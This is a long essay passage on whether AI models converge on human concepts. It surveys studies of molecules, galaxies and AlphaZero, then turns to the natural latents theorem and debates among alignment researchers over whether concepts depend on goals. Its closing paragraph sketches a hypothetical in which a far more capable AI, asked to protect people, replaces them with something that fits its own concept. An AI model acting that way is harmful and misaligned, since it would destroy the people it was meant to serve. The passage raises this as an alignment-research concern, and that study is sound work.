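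The study also included language models trained on internet text. Given molecules as strings, they agreed with the models of atomic positions about as much as specialised string models did. The language models had presumably learned about atoms only through what people wrote, yet they represented the molecules somewhat as a physics model did. However, chemists had supplied some of this structure by inventing a notation that records the bonds. The molecules in this collection were also close to their most stable shapes, so the strings contained most of the information that the positions did.

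These results support the idea that the structure of matter favours certain representations, but other results from the same study support the argument from selection. On familiar materials, models trained on the same dataset were more alike than models of the same design trained on different datasets. Nobody had described these materials in ordinary language, but the choice of which ones to simulate still shaped what the models learned.

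On large molecules unlike those in their training data, nearly all the models performed badly but represented much the same information. They had all missed important features. Models can therefore agree because they miss the same things, so a high similarity score is good evidence about the world only if the models also predict the world well. Accurate models don't always agree either. One model did well on small molecules but represented them differently from the other good models.

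People still influence the data. Researchers choose which compounds to simulate, often because they might be useful, and which approximations to use in calculating the energy. They also choose energy as the quantity to predict. These choices are less tied to what people notice in daily life than choices about what to write.

### Galaxies in pictures and spectra

An image of a galaxy records where the light comes from, while a spectrum records how much light arrives at each wavelength. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of data to test eleven families of models. Only two families had trained mainly on astronomical data. Most of the others had learned from everyday images and were tested without further training.

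Researchers first checked whether simple formulas could estimate three properties of a galaxy from a model's representation of its image: the mass of its stars, how fast it forms new stars relative to that mass, and its redshift, which is a guide to its distance. Larger models' representations generally contained more of this information, although few of the models had been trained on galaxies.

They then compared which galaxies each model represented as neighbours, with a correction for chance like that of Gröger and colleagues. Models that captured more of the physics had more of these neighbours in common. This held between visible and infrared images, and between images and spectra. In the comparison of images and spectra, no model had been trained on both. The two kinds of data share almost no surface patterns, so they are connected mostly by the galaxies themselves. Global measures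 of similarity mostly showed no such trend.

The researchers tested whether the physics was responsible for the agreement by removing the directions that encoded the three properties from 21 pairs of models. Agreement fell in all 21 pairs, while removing random directions didn't lower it.

This is the best available answer to Stakenborg's objection, because neither a photographer's taste nor a writer's vocabulary could make an image and a spectrum of the same galaxy match. It is still only a partial answer. The image models had learned mostly from pictures people took on Earth, so the study doesn't show what a model would learn without such pictures. The researchers also converted the telescope images to three colour channels to suit these models and chose three properties that astronomers already considered important.

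Where the hypothesis predicts that agreement should rise with model size, it did so in only 33% of comparisons for the DINOv3 family, against 74% for the other families. The smaller DINOv3 models were trained to imitate a larger one, and with increasing size they became more like that model and less like all others. The later tests excluded DINOv3, so the reported trends are probably stronger than they would be with all eleven families included.

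Telescope data has a bias similar to reporting bias. Distant galaxies look faint, so a survey detects only the brighter ones, which tend to be more massive. Mass and distance are therefore more strongly correlated in the data than in the universe. Borrell and colleagues found the same link between the directions for mass and redshift in the models' representations, probably because they had located those directions using galaxies from such surveys. Because human interests don't cause this bias, removing their influence from a dataset doesn't make it a representative sample.

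Two later studies limit what we can conclude from models' agreement about galaxies. Smith and Sourav (2026), in *Gestalt*, combined the representations of 22 models and found that the combination outperformed every individual model on 19 of 21 measures. The combination did better when the models' designs were more varied. Combining the models would have added nothing if they had already converged completely. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026), which examines 36 models, points out that agreement may be of little scientific use if the models only repeat the same information.

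### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It was given the rules but no human games, so it couldn't copy its concepts from human players. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the system's internal activations. For each concept, such as king safety or which side has more valuable pieces, they tested whether a simple formula could predict its value from the activations.

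Many human concepts were easy to predict, and they became easier as training went on. AlphaZero's implicit piece values also moved towards those that beginners learn, where a rook is worth about five pawns and a queen about nine. People and AlphaZero reached these concepts separately, so the concepts can't depend on reading what people have written about chess.

The method could find only concepts that the researchers already had in mind. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for concepts that people might not have thought of. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's activations that explained its choice of moves, and kept those that they could teach to another network. They then dropped patterns that human games explained as well as AlphaZero's own games did. The remaining patterns often combined familiar ideas in unusual ways, such as giving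 up material for an advantage that appeared much later.

Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four did better the second time, although they still missed some solutions. The sample was small, and practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that people can understand some concepts that are missing from centuries of human play.

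Both findings fit the idea that the game itself makes certain abstractions useful, and that people found some of them while AlphaZero, a stronger player, found more. But AlphaZero was also trained to win, which is the goal human players have. A system trained to get checkmated would still need to track the king's safety, in order to reduce it. A system rewarded for arranging its pawns symmetrically might have no use for king safety, even with the same board and legal moves. The AlphaZero studies removed human data but kept the human goal, so they can't show which concepts a system would still learn with a different goal.

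### The human selection left in each source

The scores in the table come from different measures, so they can't be ranked against one another.

| Source of data | Human selection that remains | Agreement found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions | People choose the subject, the framing and the words | Up to 0.16 of the ten nearest neighbours, where chance gives 0.01 |
| 15 million web pictures and captions | The same choices | 0.008 of the ten nearest neighbours, but stable agreement on the nearest 1% |
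| Pictures with detailed captions | People choose the pictures, but researchers ask for full descriptions | Above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind |
| Head-camera video | The child's attention, a home furnished by adults, and named categories in the tests | About 70% of the performance of a model trained on ImageNet, with no comparison to language models |
| Molecules and materials | Researchers choose the compounds, the notation and the quantity to predict | Higher between strings and atomic positions than between language and vision, but strongly dependent on the training dataset |
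| Proteins | Researchers choose which proteins to study | Nearly twice that for small molecules |
| Galaxies | Astronomers choose the instruments and properties, and most models first learned from everyday images | Agreement on neighbours rises with the physics a model captures, even between images and spectra |
| AlphaZero's games against itself | People invented the rules and the goal of winning | Many human chess concepts, and others that grandmasters could partly learn |

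## What does the theory of natural latents guarantee when the observations are text?

Models trained on text, pictures or starlight agree with one another to some degree, but measuring their agreement doesn't show when two learners must share a concept. In *Natural Latents*, the AI alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give mathematical conditions under which they must. Their work grew out of the natural abstraction hypothesis and concerns latent variables, which are quantities a learner can't observe but posits to explain what it does observe. For example, a doctor who sees a fever and a rash may posit measles.

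### Mediation and redundancy

Take a container of gas that has settled to an even temperature, and let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two separate chunks of it. The temperature, Λ, mediates between the chunks. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one chunk by examining the other. In symbols,

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).

The temperature is also redundant, because either chunk alone is enough to work it out:

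Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable with both properties a natural latent.

A mediator must contain everything the two observations share, while a redundant latent can contain only what they share, so a latent can easily have one property without the other. The complete state of the first chunk mediates, because someone who knows it can learn nothing more from that chunk, but it isn't redundant, because nobody could work it out from the second chunk. Whether the gas is above 50°C is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because a precise temperature reading from one chunk would still help to predict the other.

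### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The main theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′, perhaps from a different learner's model, is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. An earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, compares Λ to a pipe between the two observations. Anything that appears at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so someone who inspects the pipe can find it.

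To prove this, fix a value of Λ and let p be the probability that f₁(X₁) equals some value a. Since f₂(X₂) always equals f₁(X₁), it also equals a with probability p, and the probability that both equal a is also p. But the two observations are independent once Λ is fixed, so the probability that both equal a is p². Therefore p² = p, and p is either 0 or 1. This holds for every a, so Λ′ has only one possible value once Λ is known.

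If two learners each have a natural latent over the same observations, each latent determines the other, so the two contain the same information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If every mediator Bob might use determines Alice's mediator, then hers is a natural latent. Bob might use X₁ itself or X₂ itself, so each of these must determine Alice's latent, which makes it both a mediator and redundant.

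Real observations rarely meet the conditions exactly. Write H(A | B) for the bits of uncertainty about A that remain once B is known. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty that either observation leaves about Λ′. The theorem becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

One way to derive this is to split the uncertainty about Λ′ into what X₁ would resolve and what it wouldn't:

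H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁, Λ).

The last term is at most ε_red. The other term is at most the information that X₁ gives about Λ′ and X₂ together. That information is the sum of what X₁ gives about X₂ (at most ε_med) and what it adds about Λ′ once X₂ is known (at most ε_red).

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. Either batch is nearly always enough to tell which side came up more often in the other, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The bias therefore determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

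With only two flips, the bias wouldn't be even an approximate natural latent, because one flip reveals so little about it. Even slight noise can also destroy an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) describes a random bit and a copy that is replaced with a fresh coin flip 1% of the time. The two still share 0.955 bits of information, but there is no longer anything informative that someone could work out with certainty from whichever of the two bits they saw.

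A language model's predictions of text always have this kind of noise. According to the earlier post, an exact natural latent with any content requires some combinations of observations to be impossible. Language models normally give every next token at least a tiny probability, so any natural latents in their predictions must be approximate.

### The same probabilities for the same observations

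The guarantee applies to learners that agree on their observables. If P_A and P_B are the two learners' probabilities, then

P_A(x₁, x₂) = P_B(x₁, x₂)

for every possible pair of observations. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) describes this as giving two agents the same spreadsheet. They may explain the data in completely different terms, but they must end up making the same predictions about it. They must also divide the data into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. They don't have to agree about everything else they observe.

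Two language models can come close to meeting this premise. If they were trained on the same corpus and predict it well, they should give similar probabilities to the two halves of a web page. Both models' internal states then determine a natural latent over those halves, provided that the states carry all the information in the first half that bears on the second. This would help explain why language models resemble one another. But writers had already selected what the corpus contains, so the theorem concerns the natural latents of text.

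"Determines" is also a weak word. A model that stored an exact copy of the first half would have a perfect mediator, and someone could compute every redundant latent from it, even if the model had formed no concepts. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest possible mediator. This expectation is reasonable, since models with limited capacity favour widely useful patterns, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

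In a discussion of *Natural Latents* on the online forum LessWrong, one of the paper's authors warned that anyone trying to apply the work directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused". One good reason for caution is that a model's state can determine something that the model does not represent in a usable form.

### When one learner reads and the other sees

A language model and a person standing beside a flooded river have different observables, so the theorem alone doesn't connect the model's concepts with the person's.

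Let C be something the person can see, such as whether the water covers the bridge. The connection would follow if we also assumed that a reader can work out C from either one of two written reports, X₁ or X₂. Then C is redundant over the reports, so any mediator that the model uses between them determines C. The person doesn't need to predict text. If each report leaves a little uncertainty about C, the approximate version of the theorem still applies.

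The extra assumption is that writers convey the concept accurately, and do so more than once. They probably do this for bridges and floods, but seldom for how kneading dough feels in the shoulders. The argument from selection therefore casts doubt on the step needed to get from text to a person's concepts. A reader in the *Natural Latents* discussion raised a similar problem, that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining.

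The guarantee also holds in only one direction. The model's latent may contain things that the reports share but the person at the river can't see, such as a news agency's habits of phrasing.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) analyses two observers with different views of the same thing, like two people watching cameras in opposite corners of a room that contains an elephant. One view could equally be a report and the other an eyewitness's experience. For any latent Λ over views X and Y,

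I(Λ; X | Y) + I(Λ; Y | X) = [I(Λ; X, Y) − I(X; Y)] + I(X; Y | Λ).

The left side is the information about the concept that one view reveals and the other doesn't, summed over both views. The bracket is the information in the concept beyond what the views share, and the last term is the shared information that the concept doesn't explain. A concept that explains all the shared information usually has to contain more than the views share, and one observer or the other can't recover that excess.

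For two views that follow bell curves and are almost perfectly correlated, the smallest possible gap is close to half a bit on each side if the concept has to explain everything. The post concludes that an AI's version of any shared concept will differ somewhat from ours. But half a bit can matter very little. Two people who each flip a fair coin 1,000 times can both estimate its bias to within about 1.6 percentage points. Pooling their flips would improve this to about 1.1 points, a gain of half a bit, but their separate estimates would already be close. The series' *Introduction* also acknowledges that bell curves are an easy toy case and that the real world doesn't follow them even approximately.

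### Several reports of one flood

Suppose a river floods one of four towns, each equally likely, and the flood is equally likely to close the town's bridge or leave it open. Several reporters visit separately. Every report names the town and states whether the bridge is open, and the rest of the report depends on whom the reporter happened to interview.

The town and the state of the bridge, three bits together, form a natural latent over any two of the reports, because either report reveals both facts and, once a reader knows them, nothing else in one report helps to predict the other. If two models assign the same probabilities to such reports, whatever mediates between the reports in each model must therefore contain this information, however else the models differ.

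The floodwater was also equally likely to be high or low in nitrate. If nothing the reporters write depends on the nitrate level, each report leaves the full bit of uncertainty about it, so it isn't redundant and can't belong to a natural latent of the text. The data-processing inequality also implies that no training method could recover it from these reports. A chemist with two jars of the same floodwater could measure the nitrate level from either jar, so it could well be part of a natural latent over the jars.

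A latent is therefore natural only relative to a set of observations. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* illustrates this with a field of red tulips and tall yellow sunflowers. A plant's species is a natural latent over its height and colour, since either one reveals the species. If somebody painted all the tulips blue, the model would have to change to fit the new data.

Most facts about a flood appear in some reports but not in others. Suppose that either few or many families left their homes, with equal probability, and that each reporter says which with probability s, regardless of the answer. Then k reports leave (1 − s)ᵏ bits of uncertainty about whether few or many families left.

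| Share of reports that mention the evacuation | Reports in each group | Uncertainty left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 345 | 0.03 |
| 0% | Any number | 1.00 |

If half of the reporters mention the evacuation, the evacuation is a poor natural latent over two single reports but a good one over two groups of five. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping for rolls of a die. If only one reporter in a hundred mentions the evacuation, each group needs hundreds of reports, and few floods get that many. A fact that interests fewer writers therefore takes more text to become part of a natural latent.

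A natural latent of text can also be false. If every newspaper copies a wrong death count from the mayor's press release, that count can be learned from any one report and helps explain what the reports have in common. Two models would agree on it for the same reason they agree on the town.

### The writer as a latent variable

Reports of a flood by different people have the flood in common, while passages from one document also have the same writer. Suppose that half of all newspaper columnists love horses and mention them in 80% of their passages about a flood, while the others mention them in 5%. Before reading anything by a columnist, a predictor should assign a probability of 42.5% to a passage mentioning horses. After one passage that mentions horses, the probability for the same columnist's next passage rises to 76%, and after one that doesn't, it falls to 18%. Using the first passage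 to predict the second lowers the average error by about a quarter of a bit.

The flood can't explain this connection, because both kinds of columnist wrote about the same flood. To mediate between passages of a single column, a latent must include the columnist's interest as well as the facts. The interest is also nearly redundant in a longer piece. In a column of twenty passages, either half leaves only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about whether the writer loves horses. By the theorem, any exact mediator between the halves determines the writer's interest to within about 0.01 bits.

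Wentworth and Lorell give a more general example that fits writers well. In some systems that change step by step, one part stays the same while the rest gradually loses all trace of its starting state. The part that stays the same should be an approximate natural latent between an early state and a late one. Over a year, the columnist may write about the flood, then an election, then a football club, but keep bringing up horses throughout.

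Comparing different pairs of texts can separate the writer from the event. Two reports of one flood by different people have the flood in common, and two columns by one person about different events have the writer in common. A model that learned both could attribute the focus on horses to the columnist instead of concluding that floods mainly affect stables. This would give it part of what it needs to correct for how writers select what to mention. However, the theorem implies only that the model's mediators determine both, not that the model stores them separately.

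A language model can predict the next token better by representing the interests that distinguish one writer from another, but not by representing those that all writers share. If no columnist mentions nitrate, for example, the omission is the same in every document, so a variable that recorded it would never improve a prediction.

### Small mixtures of another distribution

The premise that both learners make the same predictions is stricter than it looks. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Alice and Bob each predict a pair of million-bit messages. Alice is almost certain that the second message copies the first, but gives a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a thousand trillion, to the messages being unrelated. Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated, and gives the same small probability to a copy.

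For Alice, the whole message is a natural latent, but for Bob, the natural latent is empty because the messages have almost nothing in common. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. Alice's and Bob's probabilities are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of extra prediction error used earlier, but their latents differ by a million bits. A small difference in predictions therefore doesn't guarantee a small difference in natural latents. In the *Natural Latents* discussion, an author confirms that the 2025 theorems still have this problem, although a version based on Solomonoff's theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, avoids it.

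One commenter on the 2024 post doubts that the example resembles two agents with slightly different training data, since Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds. The objection seems right for common kinds of text, because two language models would learn from a few pairs of newspaper articles whether newspapers usually copy each other. The models are more likely to differ on kinds of text that are rare in their corpora.

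Mixtures cause difficulty even for a single model, because real corpora contain many kinds of source. Suppose that 99% of pairs of flood reports are independent, while in the other 1% both newspapers print the same news agency story, with 1,000 bits of wording beyond the basic facts. Averaged over all pairs, the town and the bridge leave about 10 bits of shared information unexplained, more than three times the information in the facts, even though the facts explain everything the two reports share in 99% of pairs.

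Adding a variable for the kind of source solves this. If the latent also records whether the newspapers printed an agency story and, if so, its wording, it mediates exactly again, and a single report leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the latent. Another commenter on the 2024 post similarly suggests that realistic agents would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis and weigh the hypotheses against one another. A model that learns from many kinds of author may therefore need to represent the kind of author before its other concepts can meet the conditions.

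The 2024 post also suggests judging both learners' latents against a single true distribution, even if neither learner knows it exactly. For two models trained on the same corpus, this could be the distribution of text in that corpus. But that distribution wouldn't help us compare either model with the person at the river, because the corpus doesn't contain that person's observations.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) shows that a latent is approximately natural for each distribution in a mixture if it is approximately natural for the mixture as a whole and its errors stay the same when the proportions change slightly. In a corpus of flood reports by journalists, insurers and anglers, the extent of the flooding might meet these conditions, while the effect on trout might not, because mostly anglers write about it.

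However, the result is weak for small groups of authors. If a group wrote a fraction α of the corpus and the error over the whole corpus is ε, the result guarantees only that the error for that group is at most ε/α. With an overall error of 0.01 bits, the error could therefore be as high as 10 bits for authors who wrote a thousandth of the text.

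## Are the learned concepts relative to human goals?

A farmer and a botanist can watch the same field, predict equally well what will grow there, and still sort the plants differently. The farmer separates crops from weeds, while the botanist groups plants by ancestry. The natural latent theorem applies to learners that make the same predictions about the same observations, and does not account for their goals.

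A concept can be relative to goals in several ways:

- Goals may decide which concepts a learner forms. Someone who grows nothing may never need the concept of a weed.
- They may decide how finely a learner divides a subject. A skier distinguishes kinds of snow that a commuter lumps together.
- They may decide where a boundary falls, as when speakers' needs shift the line between two colour words.
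- The goals may belong to the writers or to the learner. A language model has no garden, but it learns from people who do.

A concept can be relative to human goals in one way and not in another. For example, people's needs influence which kinds of birds get names much more than they influence the boundaries between kinds.

### Two players on one board

Alfred Harwood's 2024 essay *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game in which only the goals differ. The board is a six-by-six grid of cells, each black or white at random. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one cell at a time, and can flip the colour of the cell under the cursor. After a million steps, it receives a score and a new board.

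Agent A gets a point for every black cell in the top half and every white cell in the bottom half. Agent B gets a point for every white cell on the outer rim and every black cell in the four-by-four square inside it. The agents are otherwise the same.

An agent with unlimited memory could store a separate instruction for each cell, so it would need no abstractions. Harwood therefore requires both agents to use short programs. The obvious way to shorten A's program is to group the cells into a top half and a bottom half. Harwood expects A to form these two concepts, and B to form concepts of the rim and the middle.

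A's concepts would be useless in B's game. The rim contains 20 of the 36 cells, ten in each half, so knowing which half a cell is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. An agent that could distinguish only the halves would do best at B's game by painting the whole board white, which scores 20 points. An agent that couldn't tell any of the cells apart could do just as well.

Harwood argues that senses, surroundings, memory and goals can each change which abstractions a learner forms. A learner with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and a person who has never seen a laptop won't have a concept of one. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can explain away each case by pointing to the difference between the learners. Harwood replies that if the hypothesis applies only to learners alike in all these ways, it comes close to the trivial claim that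 identical minds have identical concepts.

The game is limited evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Its starting colours are random, so an agent cannot learn anything about one cell from any other, and the board's only natural latent is an empty one. Every useful grouping has to come from the scoring rules. The hypothesis concerns the physical world, where the parts of most things carry a great deal of information about one another. The game proves that goals can determine concepts completely, but not that they do so in a world with more structure.

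### Pressure and a single particle

Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher, suggested to John Wentworth that even the pressure of a gas in a container is a useful abstraction only because people care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would sort the possible states of the gas by that position, and could learn almost nothing about it from the pressure.

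Wentworth replied that pressure would still be natural for someone trying to predict the particle's position from earlier measurements. A molecule of air collides with others about seven billion times a second, and each collision multiplies a small error in its predicted course by roughly a hundred or more. An error of a trillionth of the molecule's width would grow to the molecule's full width in about six collisions, or a billionth of a second. After that, an observer can do no better than use the pressure, temperature and volume. No earlier measurement helps predict still finer details of the position, so an abstraction would have nothing to summarise.

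Soto concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that pressure is natural relative to what an observer can measure, since an observer with different senses might need a different summary. On this account, an observer's goals can still lead them to discard part of the summary. For example, an engineer worried about the container bursting needs only the pressure. But observers can't recover information that the collisions have destroyed, whatever their goals.

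In the gas, physics removes nearly every distinction before anyone's goals matter, but on Harwood's board nothing does, so which distinctions matter depends entirely on goals. Most of what people write about lies in between. A gardener can't predict where each leaf on a plant will be next month, whatever the gardener wants. The plant's species will stay the same and can be used to predict the colour of the flowers, but whether the plant is a weed depends on the gardener.

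### A limited set of abstractions

In the discussion of *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth gives a more general answer to Harwood. He says the hypothesis is that every environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. A weak or specialised agent uses only some of them, and its senses and goals influence which ones. An agent with broad abilities needs nearly all of them, or at least needs to be able to pick them up when they become useful. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but they formed concepts of both as their science and technology improved.

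According to Wentworth, the natural abstraction hypothesis would be false if highly capable, general-purpose agents in the same environment failed to converge on the same abstractions because they had different goals. He expects them to converge because an agent that avoided natural abstractions might have to simulate the world in far more detail or need an enormous amount of data.

People have also learned to interpret the dances honeybees use to tell one another where to find nectar. On Wentworth's account, this would be a success for general ability. Harwood points out that it took years of work by people who specifically wanted to understand bees, which is different from converging on the bees' concepts by default. Both may be right, because Harwood is describing the concepts people use and Wentworth the concepts people can acquire.

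To explain why general ability requires so many abstractions, Wentworth told Soto about a game whose players learn how to win only near the end. Until then, they should gather resources and information that would help under many possible rules. An agent in that position has a reason to learn concepts that it may never need for its final goal.

Preparing for many goals leads to a shared set of abstractions only if the world limits which distinctions can matter, as it does in a gas. Harwood's board has no such limit. An agent that didn't know whether it would face A's rules or B's would need four groups of cells: the rim and the middle of each half. More possible rules would split these groups further, and six well-chosen yes-or-no divisions are enough to tell all 36 cells apart. The board can be coloured in 2³⁶ ways, or about 69 billion, and each could be the target in some game. An agent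 prepared for all of them would have to track every cell separately, so it would have no abstractions.

Whether the real world limits the possible concepts enough is an empirical question. Some evidence comes from how quickly people learn words. To learn an arbitrary group of cells on a 36-cell board, someone would have to be told whether each cell belongs to it. If only 64 groups were plausible, six well-chosen examples could be enough. People often understand a new word after a few examples, so they must be choosing from a fairly short list of candidates.

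A commenter on Wentworth's earlier essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives the example of a stranger who speaks another language and points to two power outlets. You would assume that the stranger means outlets, not places where you shouldn't put a screwdriver. The example supports the idea that people choose from a short list of likely concepts, but that list may come from shared goals rather than from the world, since two people who both have phones to charge have the same reasons to notice outlets.

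The commenter also thinks that some abstractions are more natural than others, with no sharp line between natural and unnatural ones. People can form the concept "head or thumb but no other body part", although it would be one of the last to come to mind.

Colour words are hard to reconcile with the claim that the set is discrete, because the best example of red can differ slightly between languages. One could reply that the whole range of colours is the natural abstraction and the boundaries within it are conventions. Another commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* makes this distinction for length. Different societies invented metres, yards and cubits, but all of them measure distance. This reply keeps the set discrete but concedes that the boundaries between colours, where people's needs had the clearest effect, are not natural.

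John Maxwell has proposed a weaker, "useful abstraction" version of the hypothesis. In the strong version, people and AI systems will converge on a single definitive set of abstractions. Maxwell claims only that a limited number of abstractions are useful for prediction, and that an AI that learns enough of them will probably learn the ones people use. His version allows two learners to choose different abstractions from the same stock, according to their goals.

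AlphaZero fits the weaker version well, since it learned many human chess concepts along with others that were new to grandmasters. But the weaker version is also less helpful to researchers who want to find a human concept in a model. If the model has many useful abstractions, they still have to find the human one and check that they haven't mistaken a similar one for it.

### Do people care about what is predictive?

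Even if people's interests determine which concepts get into text, those interests may not be arbitrary. Wentworth argues that natural abstractions carry information relevant to many things in many places, so they are likely to be relevant to whatever an agent wants. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* suggests that a small number of levers control much of what happens in the long run, and that all agents with long-term goals will want to control them. If this is right, writers' choices about what to describe might help a model by directing it towards information useful for many purposes.

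Some of what people choose to mention supports this. In a flock where 95% of the sheep are white and the rest are black, learning that a particular sheep is white provides only 0.07 bits of information, while learning that it is black provides 4.3 bits, so writers who mention the black sheep pass on the more informative cases. Tzeltal speakers also seem to notice kinds that predict how a plant looks and grows even when they don't need the plant, since they have basic names for many plants with no known use.

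But people can only take an interest in what they can notice. Bacteria killed people for thousands of years before anyone could see them or write about them. Wentworth's point about infrared light applies here too, since people did form the concept of bacteria once they had microscopes. Even so, the corpus contains centuries of writing about disease by people who didn't have that concept.

People also write a lot about things that matter little to most readers' decisions. They mention each plane crash far more often than each car crash, although travelers are usually in more danger on the road. Some of this extra attention is reasonable, because one plane crash can kill hundreds of people or reveal a fault in other planes of the same model. The rest probably reflects fear and novelty. So people's interests may be a fair guide to which concepts are useful but a poor guide to how much attention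 each deserves.

People's interest in something can also make it predictive when it wasn't before. Readers learn almost nothing about the physical world from a celebrity's divorce, but knowing about it helps them predict what other people will talk about that week.

### A world that other minds have arranged

The same thing can happen on Harwood's board. One commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* imagines both agents playing on it at once. Their goals conflict on 18 of the 36 cells, where one agent wants black and the other white. Concepts of the rim and the middle help A predict which cells B will change back, even though neither concept is useful for A's own scoring.

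Now suppose a third agent, which never plays, sees part of a finished board and has to guess the remaining colours. It knows that A and B are equally likely to have finished the board. If the top left cell is black, the player was A, because B would have made it white. The third agent can then fill in all the other cells correctly.

The identity of the player is a natural latent over the left and right sides of the board. The third agent can identify the player from either side, and once it has, nothing else on one side helps to predict the other. The random board had no such latent until the players acted on their goals.

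A language model is in a similar position to the third agent. It has to predict text that people have already arranged according to what they care about. A model that predicts gardening books benefits from the concept of a weed, whatever people use the model for later. In text, the concept is therefore relative to the writers' goals and hardly at all to the learner's.

The concepts a model learns also depend on its own training task. A model trained on the same books as a language model, but only to detect machine-written pages, might never need to learn the concept of a weed. Next-token prediction is unusually broad because it covers everything writers mention, which may be one reason language models learn so many human concepts.

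*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses chess as an example of how people invent concepts for a purpose. Nobody would classify certain pieces of wood as pawns without already having the game in mind, so the purpose comes before the concept. The essay predicts that advanced AI systems will invent many special-purpose concepts, which people might find hard to understand. A language model can learn "pawn" from text because the people who needed the concept wrote about it, but there is no such text for concepts that an AI invents for its own tasks.

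The essay suggests that AI systems are more likely to keep human concepts of things people can perceive, such as dogs and tables. There may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use, so a stronger AI would have no reason to abandon them. The essay predicts more change in physics and mathematics, where people have often replaced their own concepts with better ones. In those fields, human and AI concepts may differ more because of the limits of what people have discovered so far than because of human goals.

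### Concepts that depend on the mind that has them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts would be alien "on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that the main difference between their views was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis.

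Yudkowsky's response to Wentworth was more qualified. He expects an AI's concepts to agree noticeably with human ones where they serve only to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less agreement on concepts that concern possible actions, and the least on what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them.

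Yudkowsky gives "easy to understand" as an example of a reflective concept. People judge this partly by how much effort they need, but an AI might have no equivalent of effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven methods works on them. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, to be strongly reflective.

It is not always clear which concepts are reflective. One reply in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* lists "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not. A commenter objects that people disagree about marriage because they give different weight to law, religion and tradition. After an annulment and a divorce, a Catholic priest might say two people were never married, while a neighbour would say they were. Still, an outsider could learn both the priest's rule and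 the neighbour's without accepting either, which seems harder with "appealing".

Perhaps it isn't much harder. Another commenter points out that human values depend on what goes on inside people, but so does human behaviour. A system that predicts people well will therefore need some representation of their values. It may even need to represent ideals that people fail to live up to or can't explain. Knowing the correct answer to a mathematics problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. Similarly, knowing what a person is trying to describe would help someone predict that person's attempts to describe a better life. This argument is especially strong for language models, because they are trained largely to predict what people write.

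Wentworth later accepted part of both positions. He wrote that "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for any mind that predicts people, although he wasn't confident. But an AI would use the concept to forecast how a reader will react, without applying it to its own thinking, whereas a person can judge whether a paragraph is easy by reading it and noticing the effort.

The 2026 experiments by Chlapanis and colleagues fit this distinction between having a concept and using it. Models' ratings seemed to reflect which feelings people connect with a word, but the models seldom mentioned those feelings without being asked.

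Yudkowsky's ordering is harder to test. The strongest models in that study matched people better on emotion than on bodily movement, which looks like the reverse of what he would expect if emotion is more reflective than action. But the ratings measure how well a model represents human concepts, while Yudkowsky's claim is about the concepts an AI uses in its own thinking.

### Knowing a value without holding it

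Agent A might learn the concept of the rim only to undo B's work there. A mind can represent another's goal without sharing it, just as an actor can play a murderer convincingly without wanting to kill anyone.

Next-token prediction doesn't distinguish between good and bad values. The error, −log q, is calculated the same way whether the next word belongs to a kind character or a cruel one. A model that predicts novels well has to represent both characters' values. The commenter who argued that predictors of people will represent human values also saw little reason to expect an AI's own values to match them. The representation of human values could still help, because researchers might find it inside the AI and use it.

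If there were no such representation, they would have much less to work with. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes what could happen if natural abstraction failed badly and developers went on to build AI systems far more capable than people. If they asked such a system to protect people, it would protect whatever its nearest concept covered. It might replace people with something that met its own definition and needed fewer resources to maintain.

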